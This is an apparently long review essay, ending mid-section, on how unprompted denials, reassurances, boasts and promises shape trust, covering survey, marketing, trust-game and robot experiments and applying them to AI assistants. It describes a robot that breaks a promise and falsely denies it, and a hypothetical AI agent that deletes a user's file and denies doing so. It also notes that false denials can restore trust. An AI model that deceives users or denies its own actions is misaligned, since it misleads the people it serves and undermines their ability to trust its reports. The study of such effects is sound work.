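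This supports the idea that readers respond to whether a statement seems worth making. It gives weaker support to the claim that a denial can raise belief almost as much as an affirmation. Some of the change could also have come from rating the same statement twice, since the ratings without a source always came first. Even after reading the headlines, participants still found the official versions of events more plausible than the conspiracy theories.

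Research on correcting misinformation gives another reason not to expect every denial to backfire. Kotz, Giese and König (2023), in *How to debunk misinformation*, tested eight debunking messages with a representative sample of 4,906 Germans. The messages concerned the safety of COVID vaccines and genetically modified food, and varied in structure and type of headline. Kotz and colleagues consider the risk of such messages backfiring to be low.

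Their result is compatible with Gruenfeld and Wyer's because the two situations differ. False claims about vaccines were widespread, so readers could easily see why someone had corrected them. Gruenfeld and Wyer found the boomerang effect when people read a denial of something they already thought was false. An assistant's denial of something nobody alleged is closer to that case.

### When the "not" is forgotten

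A denial can also backfire even when listeners don't reason about the speaker. It has to mention the claim it denies, and people may later remember the claim but forget that it was denied. The Institute for Public Relations summarises research in which the more often older adults were told that a claim was false, the more likely they were to remember it as true several days later. Repetition had made the claims familiar, and people who forget where they heard a claim tend to take familiarity as a sign of truth.

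Peter and Koch (2015) found a similar pattern in an online experiment on news coverage. Corrections backfired after a few minutes, and more strongly after five days. The effect was smaller when participants formed a judgement as they read than when they relied on memory afterwards.

The two routes should therefore produce suspicion at different speeds. A user who wonders "Why did it say that?" becomes suspicious immediately, but may stop being suspicious once they think of an innocent explanation. A memory error takes time to develop. A week later, the soup user may have forgotten the sentence and remember only a vague association between the assistant and deception. Frequent denials would make this more likely by repeating the association.

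The memory studies used claims about the world, and participants may have had little else to go on when they tried to remember whether a claim was true. Someone who uses an assistant every day has their own experience of it, and a good result, such as a soup that turned out well, may count for more than a half-remembered sentence.

### Whether people are right to be suspicious

*Anger Damns the Innocent* (DeCelles, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies of how people react to accusations. The studies tested one version of the idea that innocent people don't protest too much.

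The researchers describe several of these studies in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In one, nearly 2,000 people watched clips from *Judge Faith*, a television show in which members of the public argue their cases before a judge. The angrier an accused person seemed, the guiltier viewers thought they were, even after the researchers controlled for demographics and the type of offence. In another, participants read about Andrew Smith, a fictional man accused of armed robbery. They thought he was guiltiest when he stayed silent and least guilty when he responded calmly, with anger and irritation in between. The research also included 136 professionals, such as fraud investigators and auditors, who treated anger as a sign of guilt despite their experience.

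To test whether this was accurate, the researchers gave participants an easy task, capitalising the first and last letters of paragraphs, or a harder one, finding and deleting the adverbs. They then accused everyone of failing to follow the instructions and said they might withhold a $2 bonus. Most people with the easy task had done it correctly, so the accusation was more often false for them. They also reported more anger than people with the harder task. The result was the same when the researchers compared participants by how well they had done.

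Observers treated anger as evidence of guilt, although it was actually evidence of innocence. However, the accused risked losing only $2, and someone facing prison has a stronger reason to fake outrage. The researchers saw no sign of faked anger in their studies but do not rule it out elsewhere.

These results don't show whether people are right to suspect a volunteered denial, because every suspect had been accused. An accusation explains why a suspect would deny something, whereas nothing in the soup conversation calls for a denial. An accusation also changes what silence means. Adams, one of the researchers, told the Darden School of Business that the team had no data on why people judged silence so harshly, but suggested that it leaves the accuser free to imagine motives. An assistant that answers a recipe request with only a recipe isn't silent in that sense, because nobody has accused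 it of anything.

The studies show that people can agree on how to read a cue and still be wrong, and this could also be true of volunteered denials. If training for honesty also makes a model talk about honesty more often, honest models might volunteer denials more than deceptive ones, and the suspicion would be misplaced. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often systems known to be honest or deceptive bring up honesty unasked.

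### From newspapers and suspects to AI assistants

None of these experiments tested an AI assistant that volunteered a denial, so applying them to that case is an inference. The inference is most plausible when the user had not thought of deception before the assistant mentioned it. Someone who has just read an article about lying chatbots can easily guess why an assistant might address the subject. Similarly, the Moltbook agent that wrote "We are not scary" was addressing people who may well have already had that worry. A survey that stresses confidentiality before a few harmless questions is more like the soup conversation, since respondents had no reason to think their answers were sensitive. If the user has seen the assistant do what it denies, as in some experiments with robots, the denial conflicts with direct evidence and the user does not have to guess what prompted it.

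The user must also think the assistant could know. Schwarz describes a study in which leading questions influenced witnesses only when the questioner seemed familiar with the event. A user who believes that an assistant has special knowledge of its own aims has more reason to be alarmed by a denial than one who thinks it merely produces likely text.

One objection is that people discount what interested parties say. In experiments by Dodd and Bradshaw, which Schwarz also reviews, leading questions from the researcher distorted people's memories of a car accident. The questions did not have this effect when participants believed they came from the defendant's lawyer or the driver who had caused the accident. An assistant talking about its own honesty is also an interested party, so its words might lose their influence too.

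But the lawyer benefits if listeners accept the assumption hidden in his question, which gives them a reason to reject it. An assistant gains nothing by hinting that it might be deceptive, so users can dismiss its claim ("I am not deceiving you") as self-serving and still take seriously the hint that deception was a possibility.

The effect should be weaker if users think the sentence came from a script. People who hear a recorded voice announce that a call may be monitored don't usually conclude that the company suspects them of something. The closest evidence comes from Swann and colleagues' second experiment, where some listeners were told that the interviewer's questions had been drawn from a fishbowl. These listeners had no reason to think the interviewer knew something about the person being interviewed, so they didn't treat the questions as evidence about her, though they still used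 her answers.

An unprompted denial can be much weaker evidence of bad intent if some assistants add it from a script. Suppose that 1% of well-meaning assistants and 5% of ill-meaning ones would add the denial to a recipe for their own reasons. A user who starts out 90% confident that an assistant is well-meaning should be only about 64% confident after reading it. If a further 10% of each kind add the same sentence because of standard wording, the totals become 11% and 15%, and the user's confidence should fall only to about 87%. The scripted denials carry no information about intent, but they make it harder for the user to recognize the denials that do.

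Users can sometimes tell whether a sentence is standard. A script is the obvious explanation for a sentence that appears at the end of every reply, but it is a less plausible explanation for a denial specific to the conversation, such as "I am not trying to deceive you about the lentils."

A scripted denial can still create suspicion, because a developer or operator chose to have the assistant deny deception. When a person draws a question at random from a fishbowl, the suspicion goes away because nobody chose that question for them. Users who recognise standard wording may shift from asking what the assistant is hiding to asking what happened to make the company add the denial.

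## When reassurance and self-praise gain trust and when they cost it

An AI assistant can reassure a user without denying anything or mentioning deception, for example by saying "Your messages are private" or "You can trust me." People hear similar statements from banks, shops and doctors' receptionists. These statements often do no harm to trust, and some increase it.

Reassurance and self-praise can reduce trust in two ways. First, they can bring a risk to mind. A hotel guest who hears at check-in that the rooms are very secure may start thinking about burglars and become warier of the situation, without thinking any worse of the receptionist. Second, they can reveal a wish to persuade. A car dealer who calls himself the most honest in town tells customers nothing about the cars, but they may wonder why he needs to say it and become warier of him.

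### Confidentiality promises in surveys

Surveys offer the best-studied parallel, because survey organisations routinely promise to keep answers confidential and can count how many people then take part. *A Proposed Model for Tailoring Confidentiality Information* (Edgar, Ridolfo and colleagues, 2018) reviews this research, including work by Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992), who found that highly elaborate promises could make people more apprehensive about giving information. Singer and her co-authors proposed that people take a promise of a great deal of protection as a sign that the survey will probably ask something intrusive.

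A 1986 study in the same review tested something closer to an assistant's unprompted reassurance. When researchers reminded people about confidentiality midway through a survey, more of them declined to answer some questions, including those about income.

Across many experiments, though, confidentiality assurances don't consistently harm or help response. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found no support for the idea that stronger assurances generally improve response. They did improve it by a small but statistically significant amount when the questions were sensitive.

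An assurance with an average effect near zero may still encourage some people and deter others. Edgar and colleagues cite a health survey in which about 13% of respondents expressed privacy concerns. To illustrate with otherwise invented figures, suppose an assurance persuades 20% of worried people, who would otherwise have refused, to take part, and puts off 3% of everyone else. With 130 worried people in every 1,000, the survey gains 26 respondents and loses 26. If more sensitive questions worry 500 of the 1,000, it gains 100 and loses 15. The same assurance could therefore have no net effect in one survey and increase participation in another, even if each group reacts the same way in both.

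Many people also skim these statements so they can get started, and some can't remember them shortly afterwards. Dillman, Singer and Clark sent census questionnaires to a national sample of 30,000 US households with one of two prominent confidentiality assurances. The choice of assurance had no significant effect on how many households replied, but telling people that they were legally required to reply did.

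Precise numbers don't seem to help much either. *Communicating disclosure risk in informed consent statements* tested several wordings in invitations to imaginary surveys. One put the chance that someone would connect a person's name with their answers at less than one in a million, while others promised confidentiality "except as required by law" or "to the fullest extent of the law". The wording had little effect on people's stated willingness to take part but some effect on how they saw the risks and benefits, so they had apparently taken it in.

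Van der Haer and Meidert (2014), in *Undisclosed privacy*, expected that emphasising privacy would discourage people. They invited 2,623 first-year students at the University of Konstanz to an online survey. Everyone who opened it saw the same privacy text on the welcome screen. Some had also received the full text in their invitation e-mail, some saw it in bold, and some had to tick a box confirming they had read it. In the main analysis, none of these changes had a significant effect.

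The researchers concluded from a further analysis that the long e-mail and the tick box together made students more likely to abandon the survey. Their own figures make this doubtful. About 24% of students abandoned it whether they had both features or neither. The group with the short e-mail and the tick box stood out, with only about 14% giving up, so more emphasis did not reliably produce more worry.

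The reassurance told students that someone could in theory identify them from their answers, but that staff lacked the organisational capacity to do so and the university had promised not to. Every student who reached the welcome screen saw this text, so the experiment can't show whether it alarmed anyone.

### How thinking about a risk changes decisions

In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, Couper, Singer and colleagues (2010) tested whether bringing a risk to mind, without making any additional promise, is enough to make people warier. Before considering invitations to imaginary surveys, half the participants answered a few questions about privacy and the other half answered questions about using computers. Among the 4,603 people in the analysis, those asked about privacy were less willing to take part, by about 0.4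 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This effect was small; a sensitive topic, such as sex or personal finances, lowered willingness by about 2.7 points.

All the invitations promised confidentiality, and some added that there was no chance of anyone connecting the person's name with their answers. People given this added assurance were no more willing to take part than people whose invitations didn't mention the chance of this happening. However, the invitations that mentioned the chance also described a possible harm, such as the break-up of a relationship, which may have cancelled out the reassurance.

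Interviews can show how people interpret such statements. Edgar, of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and her colleagues at other statistical agencies had to explain a new law to survey respondents. It allowed the Department of Homeland Security to monitor electronic traffic to and from federal agencies to protect against hackers. Six agencies interviewed 151 people in all. Each person read a confidentiality pledge, discussed any concerns, received more detail and then discussed them again.

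Every agency found that some people felt assured by the pledge but lost that assurance after getting the extra detail. One said the new information reminded him that hackers might get his data, whereas "before I hadn't even thought about it." Another man, who had distrusted the government from the start, treated the explanation as evidence of a past incident: "You don't see these types of disclaimers unless something has already happened." The extra detail calmed some worried people, but more of them stayed worried.

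These interviews can't show how common each reaction is, and they probably increased people's alarm in two ways. Some of the extra detail was unwelcome news, such as the possibility that private contractors would do the monitoring. The interviewers also kept asking people whether they had concerns. In Couper and colleagues' experiment, a few questions about privacy made people less willing to take part.

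### Noticing a wish to persuade

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) uses the term "persuasion knowledge" for people's beliefs about how and why others try to influence them, and about how to respond. In this model, consumers use an advertisement or sales pitch to judge both the product and the company behind it. A shopper who recognises "only two left in stock" as a sales tactic may ignore it, and may also think less of the shop.

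People don't always make this inference. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of online textbook notes, summarises work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that whether people make it depends on how easily a persuasive motive comes to mind and how much spare mental capacity the listener has. A user struggling with a broken spreadsheet might not notice an assistant's "I always put you first", but might find the same words suspicious in a casual chat.

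Persuasion knowledge also takes time to acquire. Isaac and Calder (2025) describe it in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* as literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. Most people have seen advertisements all their lives but have used AI assistants for only a few years. They may miss a tactic that only assistants use, or judge an assistant by what they know about salespeople.

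The social psychologist Steven Fein and his colleagues found that people who suspected an ulterior motive thought harder about why someone had acted as they did, and were less ready to take the behaviour as a sign of the person's character. They would still reach a firm conclusion if they learned something that made other explanations less plausible. Three further studies suggested that suspicion can lower people's opinion of someone even when they aren't convinced that the ulterior motive affected the behaviour, particularly if that person's actions could affect them. A user who wonders whether an assistant is trying to win them over might therefore like it less even after deciding that it probably isn't.

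In those three studies, people became suspicious because of background information about the situation. An assurance would have to create the suspicion by itself.

### Boasts by able and less able people

*Impression management attenuates the effect of ability on trust in economic exchange* (Reimann, Hüller and colleagues, 2022) reports online experiments with 5,606 people on how self-praise affects trust. In one, participants imagined buying a television from a slightly suspicious-looking website. The researchers gave the vendor either good or poor customer reviews to make him seem more or less able. Half the participants also read a message in which he claimed, among other things, that he had never failed to deliver as promised.

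In a second experiment, participants imagined working for a company whose new vice president had either six years' experience in the industry or none. They read an e-mail from the vice president, who in half the cases claimed to be the best person for the job. In a third experiment, participants considered the television vendor again and said how much of an imaginary $300 bonus they would pay him in advance. The first two experiments used trust scales on which higher numbers meant more trust.

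| Average result | More able, no boast | More able, boast | Less able, no boast | Less able, boast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the vendor | 3.98 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| Trust in the vice president | 4.09 | 2.97 | 3.06 | 2.52 |
| Advance payment to the vendor | $29.87 | $20.76 | $11.77 | $12.07 |

Boasting lowered the more able person's rating more each time. In the first row, part of the difference may arise because the less able vendor's rating was already so low that it could hardly fall. The vice president's ratings are better evidence because the less able one started higher. In the vendor experiment, participants who didn't see the boast solved a word puzzle instead, so any message from the vendor, even a modest one, might have lowered trust by comparison. The vice president experiment avoids this problem because everyone read an e-mail.

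Reimann and colleagues' explanation is that many societies expect modesty, and that people hold those who are capable to a higher standard of kindness and honesty. In one experiment, good reviews raised ratings of benevolence and integrity, as well as ability, for the vendor who didn't boast. Boasting removed the gain in benevolence and most of the gain in integrity, and these two ratings statistically accounted for the effect on trust. But participants gave all the ratings in one questionnaire, so the analysis can't prove that they judged the vendor's character before deciding how far to trust him. Another experiment replaced the boast with a warning that the television might soon sell out, and the results were similar.

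Boasting may also be weak evidence of ability. In an exploratory survey, people who rated their own ability highly reported promoting themselves about as much as people who rated it low (averages of 2.72 and 2.78). If these self-ratings reflect actual ability, skilled and unskilled people are about equally likely to boast, so listeners learn almost nothing about a person's skill from a boast. They may still count it against the person's character.

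The researchers also ran a field experiment on Facebook, showing 101,520 users advertisements for a coffee machine. Of the users shown the plain version, 0.091% clicked, compared with 0.056% of those shown the boastful version. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 46 people against 28. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Both versions presented the seller as highly able, so the experiment can't show that boasting hurts able sellers more than it hurts others. People also ignore advertisements for many reasons besides distrust.

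Most people seem to expect boasting to reduce trust. In one experiment, participants split a $1 bet among four vendors according to which one they thought other people would trust most. On average, they put 78 cents on the able vendor who didn't boast and 17 cents on the able vendor who did.

### Assurances that gain trust

Advertisers nevertheless keep telling people to trust them, and experiments suggest that this can work. *You can trust me* (Fuan Li, 1999) reports two experiments on such appeals. When an advertisement included one, people found the brand more trustworthy, liked it more and were more inclined to try it. In 2006, Li and Miniard tested an advertisement for an invented car repair company. Adding "You can trust us to do the job for you" made the company seem more trustworthy and made people more willing to use it.

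Several differences could explain why these companies gained trust and the television vendor lost it. The vendor claimed a perfect record, which is hard to believe, while the repair company only said that it would do the job. Readers expect advertisements to praise what they sell, so the appeal revealed no new motive. The company was also unknown, so readers had no reason to hold it to the standard they would apply to an able seller. Many people also worry about dishonest mechanics, and the appeal may have answered a concern they already had. No experiment here tested these explanations against each other.

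The measures also differed. Ratings of trustworthiness may partly repeat the advertisement's wording, and people can say they intend to try a brand without committing to anything. Facebook clicks measured actual behavior, and the boast did worse on that measure.

Li also found that an elaborate appeal, which gave reasons for trusting the brand, worked better than a simple one. This may be consistent with the finding that elaborate confidentiality promises make people wary, because the effect of extra detail can depend on its content. A car repair company that adds "our mechanics have 20 years' experience" gives customers a reason to trust it, but respondents have more to worry about when a survey adds a paragraph about hackers and contractors.

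Admitting a weakness can make a boast more acceptable. *The Credibility Dilemma*, a conference poster by Wald, Chaudhry and Risen, covers ten studies. People first got a good or bad impression of a speaker, for example through a poor test result. The speaker then boasted, with or without a disclaimer such as "I'm not that good at writing, but…". When people already had a low opinion of the speaker, the disclaimer made the speaker seem warmer (by about half a standard deviation in one study) and more trustworthy. Wald and colleagues think the admission signals sincerity and shows that speakers know how others see them.

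When people already thought well of the speaker, the disclaimer didn't help and sometimes lowered their opinion. Saying "I'm not that good at writing" just after failing a writing test acknowledges what everyone has seen, but saying it after a good result introduces a doubt that listeners didn't have.

Prior trust matters too. Herbst, Finkel and colleagues (2012) studied the rapid disclaimers at the end of advertisements. Fast disclaimers made people less willing to buy from brands they distrusted or didn't know, but had no effect for brands they trusted. This held even when the disclaimer contained good news about the product, so people seem to have reacted more to the speed than to the content.

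This can be reconciled with Reimann and colleagues' finding that the more highly rated vendor lost most by boasting, because customers had rated that vendor as capable, which is different from knowing and trusting him. A reputation for skill may raise people's expectations of a speaker without protecting the speaker when they begin to wonder about motives.

### Predictions for AI assistants

These experiments concerned surveys, sellers and colleagues. They support predictions about AI assistants, which experiments on assistants would have to test.

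An assurance should help most when the user already has the risk in mind. "This conversation is private" should make a user more willing to upload medical records if they were hesitating over privacy. If they only want a soup recipe, it should have no effect or a slightly negative one. Worried users probably won't welcome every reassurance, because the television vendor lost trust by boasting even though participants knew that his website looked suspicious. The assurance would have to address their particular worry, and the interviews at the statistical agencies suggest that many people would stay worried even then.

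For users without a particular concern, a short statement with a link to the details should work better than a long one. Edgar and colleagues cite research in which survey respondents preferred this format. If an assistant does say more, a checkable reason, such as "you can delete this conversation in the settings", should gain more trust than a list of the dangers it protects against. The difference may be small, since changing the appearance or content of an assurance had little effect in the Konstanz and census experiments.

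An assurance should be less effective when the speaker obviously stands to gain from it. Users should be more suspicious of "You can trust my recommendation" beside a link to a paid subscription than in a conversation about which poem to read at a wedding. This prediction is based on the theory of persuasion knowledge and Fein's work, because none of the experiments on boasts or confidentiality promises compared the same statement from speakers with more and less to gain.

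If people react to assistants as they did to the vendor, highly capable assistants should lose more trust by praising their own character than less capable ones. Many assistants may be in the able vendor's position, since the Reddit users in Mao and colleagues' experiment rated the AI assistant much higher for ability than for benevolence. For these assistants, saying "I always have your best interests at heart" could lower the trust they had earned with good answers. By the same reasoning, saying "I got that last calculation wrong, but I'm confident about this one" should help an assistant whose mistake the user has noticed. An assistant with no visible mistakes would gain little by opening with a statement that it is bad at arithmetic.

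The prediction about ability is the least certain, because it depends on a norm of modesty that people may not apply to software. Users who regard an assistant as a tool might find its boasts irrelevant, or they might attribute them to the company that built it and judge the company instead. In the first television experiment, about 17% of participants thought of the vendor as an organisation. The researchers found no reliable sign that boasting affected these participants differently, but the group was so small that they could easily have missed a difference.

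## Promises that robots make and break

A specific promise is easier to check than a boast or a general reassurance because it is soon kept or broken. Researchers can stake money or points, let a person or a machine make a promise, and record whether the listener acts on it. In some experiments, a robot then breaks its promise and tries to regain the listener's trust.

### The trust game

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used a game that two players, A and B, play once. A can stay out, in which case each player gets $5. If A comes in, B has two options:

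- Don't Roll gives B $14 and A nothing.
- Roll gives B $10, and a die decides what A gets: $12 on any number from 2 to 6, and nothing on a 1. A's average payment is $10.

Because of the die, A can't tell whether receiving nothing was due to B's selfishness or an unlucky roll. Clients are often in this position. When a repaired roof leaks again, the owner may not know whether the builder skimped or the storm was unusually bad.

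If both players care only about money, B will take $14 rather than $10. A can foresee this and will stay out, so they get $5 each when they could have averaged $10. A message from B shouldn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs and B wants A to come in whatever B plans to do, since $10 and $14 are both better than $5.

In practice, letting B send A a written note raised the share of As who came in from 56% to 74% and the share of Bs who chose Roll from 44% to 67%. In a second version, staying out paid $7 each, which made coming in less attractive. Messages again raised both shares, from 23% to 47% for As and from 25% to 49% for Bs.

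Promises accounted for much of this. Across the two versions, 48 Bs promised or said they intended to choose Roll, and 38 of them did. Of the 43 who made no promise, only 14 chose Roll. Among the Bs who chose Roll, 73% had promised to, compared with 26% of those who chose Don't Roll. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, so a promise was moderately good evidence that B would choose Roll, even though it was free to make and not binding.

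The As treated a promise as evidence. After a promise, 79% came in, compared with 37% without one. In the $7 version, an A who came in could expect about $8.30 on average after a promise and about $1.60 without one.

The Bs chose whether to promise, so the ratio may partly reflect cooperative people being more likely to promise. But this can't explain why Bs as a whole chose Roll more often when they could send messages, so communicating seems to have changed what some of them did.

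### Why people keep their word

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is guilt aversion: people feel bad when they give others less than those others expected. In their model, the guilt B feels after choosing Don't Roll depends on how likely B thinks A considered Roll to be:

B's payoff from Don't Roll = 14 − (B's sensitivity to guilt × 10 × the probability B thinks A gave to Roll)

Suppose B's sensitivity to guilt is 0.6. If B believes that A put the chance of Roll at 50%, guilt lowers the value of Don't Roll to B by $3, to $11, which B still prefers to the $10 from Roll. If a promise raises A's expectation to 80%, and B knows this, guilt lowers the value of Don't Roll by $4.80, to $9.20, so B keeps the promise and chooses Roll.

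Another explanation is lie aversion, which means people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expected. In this game, B keeps a promise if breaking it feels worse than losing $4, the difference between the two payments.

The evidence for guilt aversion was that Bs who chose Roll gave higher estimates of how strongly As had expected that choice. In the $5 version with messages, their average estimate was 73%, compared with 45% among Bs who chose Don't Roll. But people who have already decided to cooperate may simply assume that others expected them to.

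Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations by swapping partners. Pairs drawn from 192 students exchanged messages, and then a computer picked one student in each pair to choose between Roll and Don't Roll. It also gave half of these deciders a new partner. Deciders who were switched could read their new partner's earlier conversation and see whether someone else had promised that person a Roll. The partners didn't know whether a swap had taken place, so a promise raised their expectations just as much either way.

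Deciders who had made a promise chose Roll 73% of the time when they stayed with the same partner. When they were switched to a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, they chose Roll only 54% of the time, almost the same as when the new partner had received no promise (52%). This was despite deciders knowing that people who had received a promise expected more. They seem to have cared about keeping their word to the person they had promised, which fits lie aversion better than guilt aversion.

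Why people keep promises is still unsettled. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free-form notes with a bare promise that B could send or not, and it worked little better than no message. They interpreted their results as support mainly for guilt aversion and partly for lie aversion. People also don't seem to keep promises merely because somebody is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind version of the original game, designed to remove concerns about reputation, whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

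On either explanation, a promise is evidence only if the speaker minds disappointing the listener or minds breaking their word. A listener who thinks a machine minds neither has no such reason to believe its promise, although its maker may have given it some other reason to keep the promise. If ready-made promises have little effect even between people, as the bare-promise result suggests, an assistant's stock phrases may have little effect too.

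### A humanoid robot, a talking box and an actress

In 2019, researchers ran the trust game with 162 students at the University of Pisa, using the original payoffs in euros. Every student played A, and B was either a humanoid robot with a realistic woman's face, a light-emitting box with a speaker, or a professional actress. The actress had recorded the lines for the robot and the box. When she took part in person, she wore the robot's hair and clothes and kept her face still.

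B spoke one of eight sentences taken from notes in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment. Four contained a promise to choose Roll, and the other four contained no promise. The student then chose privately whether to come in.

Overall, 80% came in with the robot, 77% with the box and 60% with the actress. The promise had no statistically significant effect for any of the three.

The researchers then divided the students by how humanlike they had rated their partner, from 1 to 7. Among those who gave the robot a high rating, 100% came in after a promise and 85% after an empty message. The figures for the actress were 86% and 53%, while promises made no difference for the box.

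This pattern fits the idea that promises work because speakers dislike lying. The researchers suggest that students who saw the robot as humanlike may also have expected it to mind breaking its word. But the evidence is thin. Splitting 162 people by partner, message and rating leaves about 13 in each group. The published percentages and test result for the robot fit 10 out of 10 students coming in after a promise and 11 out of 13 after an empty message, in which case the whole effect would come from two people.

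The researchers also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction and halve the p-value. These gave p-values of 0.097 for the robot and 0.030 for the actress. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.06, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers report a much stronger result for the robot from a second test, which shuffles the data at random to see how often chance produces a difference this large. But if only two people stayed out, chance alone would put both in the empty-message group about 31% of the time, so that result is hard to accept.

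Students also rated the robot's human-likeness after choosing. Trusting it with money might have led them to rate it as more human, and so might hearing a promise from it. The students who gave high ratings would then be different sorts of people depending on the message, so comparing them across messages would not isolate the promise's effect. Asking for the ratings before the message would largely avoid this problem.

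Among the students who rated the actress low on human-likeness, 47% came in overall, but only 37% of those who had heard a promise did. Oddly, then, a larger share must have come in after the empty message than after the promise. The group was small, so this may be chance, but it would explain why the promise had no significant effect overall despite a sizeable gain among the other students.

A promise could not have helped the machines much, because more than three-quarters of students opted in to playing with them. Students trusted the box about as much as the robot, although they thought it less humanlike. This suggests people can rely on a machine without thinking it cares about keeping its word. They may expect a machine to cooperate because someone designed it to.

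The robot's promise was probably worthless as evidence of what it would choose. The robot and the box chose between Roll and Don't Roll using a simulated mood, which changed with the student's behaviour in the room. Nothing in the description of these rules connects the choice to the message, so the robot would have been as likely to choose Roll after an empty message. If the promise did influence the students who found the robot humanlike, they responded to it as they might to a person's promise.

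### A robot that broke its promise

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had a robot called Echo break a promise to the person sitting opposite. The 82 participants played ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game in which players scored points by shooting asteroids. Players occasionally received a power-up and had to choose between destroying every asteroid on the screen for extra points and immobilising their opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds.

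Before the third round, Echo said that immobilising each other was in neither player's interest and added, "I promise I won't immobilize you." During the round, it immobilised the participant anyway. For half the participants it presented this as a slip ("Oh no! I hit the wrong button!"), and for the other half as deliberate ("Yes! You're immobilized!"). At the end of the round, Echo either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied pressing the button and said it didn't know how it had happened.

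Participants received their own power-up in the next round, so they could retaliate at once. Retaliating meant giving up points, since the immobilising option earned participants about 58 points on average and the asteroid option about 90. After the last round, participants also rated their trust in Echo and how far they agreed that it had lied to them.

| How Echo presented the act, and its response | Immobilised Echo at the first chance | Trust in Echo (1 to 7) | Agreed that Echo lied (1 to 7) |
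|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, apology | 14% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| Slip, denial | 29% | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| Deliberate, apology | 30% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Deliberate, denial | 60% | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

The two figures marked "about" follow from other averages in the paper.

Denying the act doubled the retaliation rate, whether Echo had presented it as a slip or as deliberate. Presenting the act as deliberate also roughly doubled the rate, whichever response followed. By the participants' second and third power-ups, the retaliation rate no longer differed between acts presented as slips and those presented as deliberate.

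The trust ratings show a different pattern. Participants trusted Echo more if it apologised after a slip. They trusted it slightly more if it denied a deliberate act, although that difference was too small to be statistically reliable by itself. The group that retaliated most therefore gave the second-highest trust ratings.

Some participants may have immobilised Echo for strategic reasons rather than to retaliate, since doing so stopped it scoring for 15 seconds. Most participants mentioned strategy when they explained their choices. But many of those who immobilised Echo at the first opportunity said they had wanted to get back at it. Strategy also doesn't explain why a denial would make immobilising Echo twice as common.

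A quarter of the participants (20 people) said they had made Echo a promise in return, and some had done so aloud. Although Echo had broken its own promise, 90% of them never immobilised it, compared with 52% of the other participants. Sebo and colleagues suggest that those who made promises may have been trusting people who keep promises to everyone. If so, their promises showed that they were cooperative but may not have changed what they did.

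The experiment had no group in which Echo stayed silent after breaking its promise, and none in which it immobilised the player without first making a promise. The results can be used to compare apology with denial, but they can't show whether either was better than silence, or how much trust Echo lost by breaking its promise.

### Why denial sometimes works

Sebo and colleagues based their design on a well-known experiment on trust between people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to imagine they were hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter confronted an applicant with a report that she had filed an incorrect tax return in her previous job. Some heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, a failure of ability (which Kim and colleagues call competence). Others heard that she had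 made the error on purpose, a failure of integrity. The applicant then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

When a job candidate was accused of a failure of ability, students generally judged her integrity more favourably and were more willing to hire her if she apologised than if she denied it. Denial worked better when the accusation concerned her integrity.

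Kim and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people give more weight to good evidence about someone's skill and to bad evidence about someone's honesty. A translator who has produced one excellent translation of a difficult poem has shown that she can do it, and a later mistake doesn't change that. A cashier who has stolen from the till once has shown that he is willing to steal, and months of honest work may not restore his employer's confidence. Someone who apologises for a lack of skill therefore admits a forgivable fault and suggests that they will improve, while someone who apologises for dishonesty confirms the fault that people find hardest to overlook.

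Echo's trust ratings follow the same pattern as the accountant's, but retaliation differs, since denial did worst after a deliberate act. One plausible reason is that Echo denied what the player had just seen. Kim and colleagues' recruiter had only hearsay, so the applicant could have been telling the truth when she denied the accusation, and she offered another explanation for it. Echo's opponents had watched their own spaceship stop moving and heard the robot react to what it had done. Echo then denied pressing the button and offered no other explanation. Even after the supposed slip, its denial contradicted its earlier statement that it had hit the wrong button. This could be why denial doubled retaliation in both cases.

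Other evidence suggests this explanation is incomplete. In a second study with 444 students, Kim and colleagues added an official ruling that the accountant was guilty or innocent. A guilty ruling generally hurt her more if she had denied the accusation than if she had apologised. But when she was guilty of a deliberate act, whether she had denied it or apologised made almost no difference on most measures, including how honest students thought she was.

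Companies can benefit from false denials too. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, compared denial with apology as responses from a company accused of corruption. Even when the evidence against the company was strong, denial did more than apology to restore people's views of its integrity and benevolence. The two responses did equally well on perceived ability and on people's willingness to trust the company.

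Echo's denial also seems to have worked to some extent. After the deliberate act, participants agreed less strongly that Echo had lied if it denied the act (5.05) than if it apologised (6.50). The wording may explain this. In the apology, Echo admitted breaking its promise ("I promised I wouldn't, and I did"). After the denial, participants could still suspect a technical fault, even though the robot had cheered.

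Echo's opponents had also suffered the harm themselves, received the robot's promise personally, and had a chance to retaliate within about a minute. Kim's and Fuoli's participants, who were students and members of the public, judged the conduct of a stranger or a company and had nobody to punish. Sebo and colleagues think the first power-up may have reflected an immediate, visceral reaction, while the questionnaire reflected a more considered one. Before participants filled it in, they had also played several more rounds and seen Echo use a later power-up harmlessly. An experiment that varied only whether players could see who pressed the button would test the explanation more directly.

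For AI assistants, the closest parallel is an agent that deletes a user's file and then denies it, even though the deletion is visible in its activity log. A denial may do less damage when users have no such record, but then they also can't tell whether it is true. Sebo and colleagues warn designers that because a denial or an excuse can restore trust even when it is false, a robot could be built to mislead people about what it can do and what it is set to do.

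### What a promise repairs

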